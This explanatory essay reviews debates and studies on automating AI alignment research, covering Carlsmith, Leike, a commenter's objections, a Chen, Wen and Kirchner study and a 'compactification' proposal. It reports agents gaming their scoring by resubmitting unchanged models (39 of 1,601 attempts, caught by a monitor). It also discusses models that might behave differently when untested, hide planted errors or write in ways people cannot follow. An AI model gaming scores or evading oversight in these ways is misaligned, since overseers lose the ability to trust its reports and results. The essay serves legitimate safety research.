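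People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including the finding that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in other ways. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside the models they study and run experiments at computer speed.

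He therefore suggests automating empirical research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight. In one, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reproduce those results. In another, they would build a simulated society, have models forecast its future, and run it forward to see which forecasts were right.

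The automated researchers could also study how models work, which would help people judge research by its source. A reviewer who can't fully check a paper might still trust it after learning enough about the model that wrote it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

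#### How far the empirical work reaches

Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk, which is step 4 of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, but he expects that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will require them.

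*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) counts the design of tests and measures as conceptual work, although researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. On this view, agents may soon be able to run almost any experiment while people still struggle to say which results would matter. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives an example of a question that is hard to turn into a score: whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

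Judging research by its source may also be unreliable. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has mainly read its models' written reasoning to see how their training carries over to new situations. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, developers would have to rely on automated researchers before having a theory that tells them how far to trust those researchers.

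### Can people still follow the research?

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike argues that developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust to do it well. Human researchers will be able to understand the model's work because it is in their own field.

Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. But he doesn't think this has to delay the automation of alignment research, because many areas of the field already have a measure of progress. He suggests that developers could make up for a model's poor sense of which ideas are worth pursuing by training it on examples of good choices, or by letting it try many things, keeping the interesting findings and replicating those many times.

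Replication would remove lucky results, but it wouldn't fix a flaw in the experiment itself, such as a safety test that an unsafe model can pass every time.

Leike adds that such decisions take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. They may matter much more than their share of that time, since a researcher can spend an hour choosing an experiment and a month running it.

#### Small judgements and shared errors

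A commenter on Leike's post raises two deeper objections. The first is that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and a field that relied on one family of models would lose this protection. The second is that fuzzy judgement occurs throughout research, so nobody can check it as a separate task at the end. A model that writes code for an experiment constantly decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and people can't feasibly review all those decisions.

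Leike agrees that shared errors are a concern. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He also replies that most of the small judgements arguably don't matter much.

He is probably right about most of them, but reviewers need to know which ones matter. Suppose a project involves 200 small decisions and only two could change its conclusion. A reviewer who checks 20 at random will miss both about 81% of the time. A good reviewer does better by knowing where to look, but that knowledge would help less if agents made unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

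The commenter also doubts that models' judgement will stay sound once they do work that people can't, because they will have less human work to learn from. Leike answers that a human-level automated researcher can learn from data collected from human researchers, and that going far beyond human level is a problem for the automated researcher to solve. This answer is reassuring only if the automated researcher's judgement is already trustworthy.

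The commenter replies that the greater worry is that people won't understand how a model judges which research is good. Experienced scientists already find it hard to explain why an idea seems promising, and a model might produce many papers' worth of research in a week. Developers would then have to let it follow hunches they don't understand or give up much of the speed they wanted.

Researchers could test whether people catch the errors that matter. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI-made research without telling them and counting how many flaws they find, but its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. Like Leike's test with planted flaws, the contest would cover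 only mistakes that someone had thought of.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how well automation can work when success can be measured. As in the earlier study of weak-to-strong training, Claude agents proposed methods and a server scored them. This time the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and hiding uncertainty.

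For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote a short description of a method before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. Their score combined three to five public tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

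They then took the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three tests scores 0.40. One that closes 80%, 80% and 5% scores 0.32, although its ordinary average is higher.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI model invented new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, these methods reduced it in almost every comparison. But when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over.

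The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures these ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

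#### Side effects and cheating

These methods may have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. In the full results, given in the blog version *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scores for this ability fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities, because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

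A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. None of the cheats became a reported method.

One experiment came close to the staged plans in which each model helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released model scored 72%. But Sonnet was optimising the audit score itself, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

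#### Why this leaves the harder part open

People had already chosen the ten failures and the tests, and read examples from each test to check that it measured the right thing. The agents only had to raise the scores. A safety assessment also has to establish whether the tests cover everything that matters in the next model and whether that model would behave the same way when it wasn't being tested. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to raise.

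They chose measurable failures partly because work on them is safer to automate, and they list scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Leike lists it among the measurable tasks because researchers can calculate a PGR for it. The two positions are compatible because a PGR measures how well a method works on tasks with an answer key, and someone still has to judge whether the method would work on tasks without one.

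### Compressing research for review

If agents produce thousands of papers, people will need a way to keep up. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent regularly produces a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more conclusions it predicts correctly, the higher the first agent's reward.

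Suppose the second agent reads five new studies and correctly predicts 900 of 1,000 conclusions. An agent with similar training might have predicted 850 of them without reading the studies, so developers would have to measure how much the studies improved the second agent's predictions.

Reviewers could examine five studies much more thoroughly than 1,000, and a safety assessment based on five would have fewer connections to work out. The method might also reveal shared assumptions. If hundreds of papers depend on one theory of how models behave, stating that theory is an efficient way to help the second agent predict their conclusions, and reviewers could then question the theory.

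But the reward measures whether the summary matches the papers, and a false theory that all the papers share would help the second agent just as much as a true one. The first agent might also learn to write in a way that another model understands but people don't. Developers could guard against that by having people make some of the predictions, but they would still need an experiment that doesn't assume the theory to find out whether it is true.
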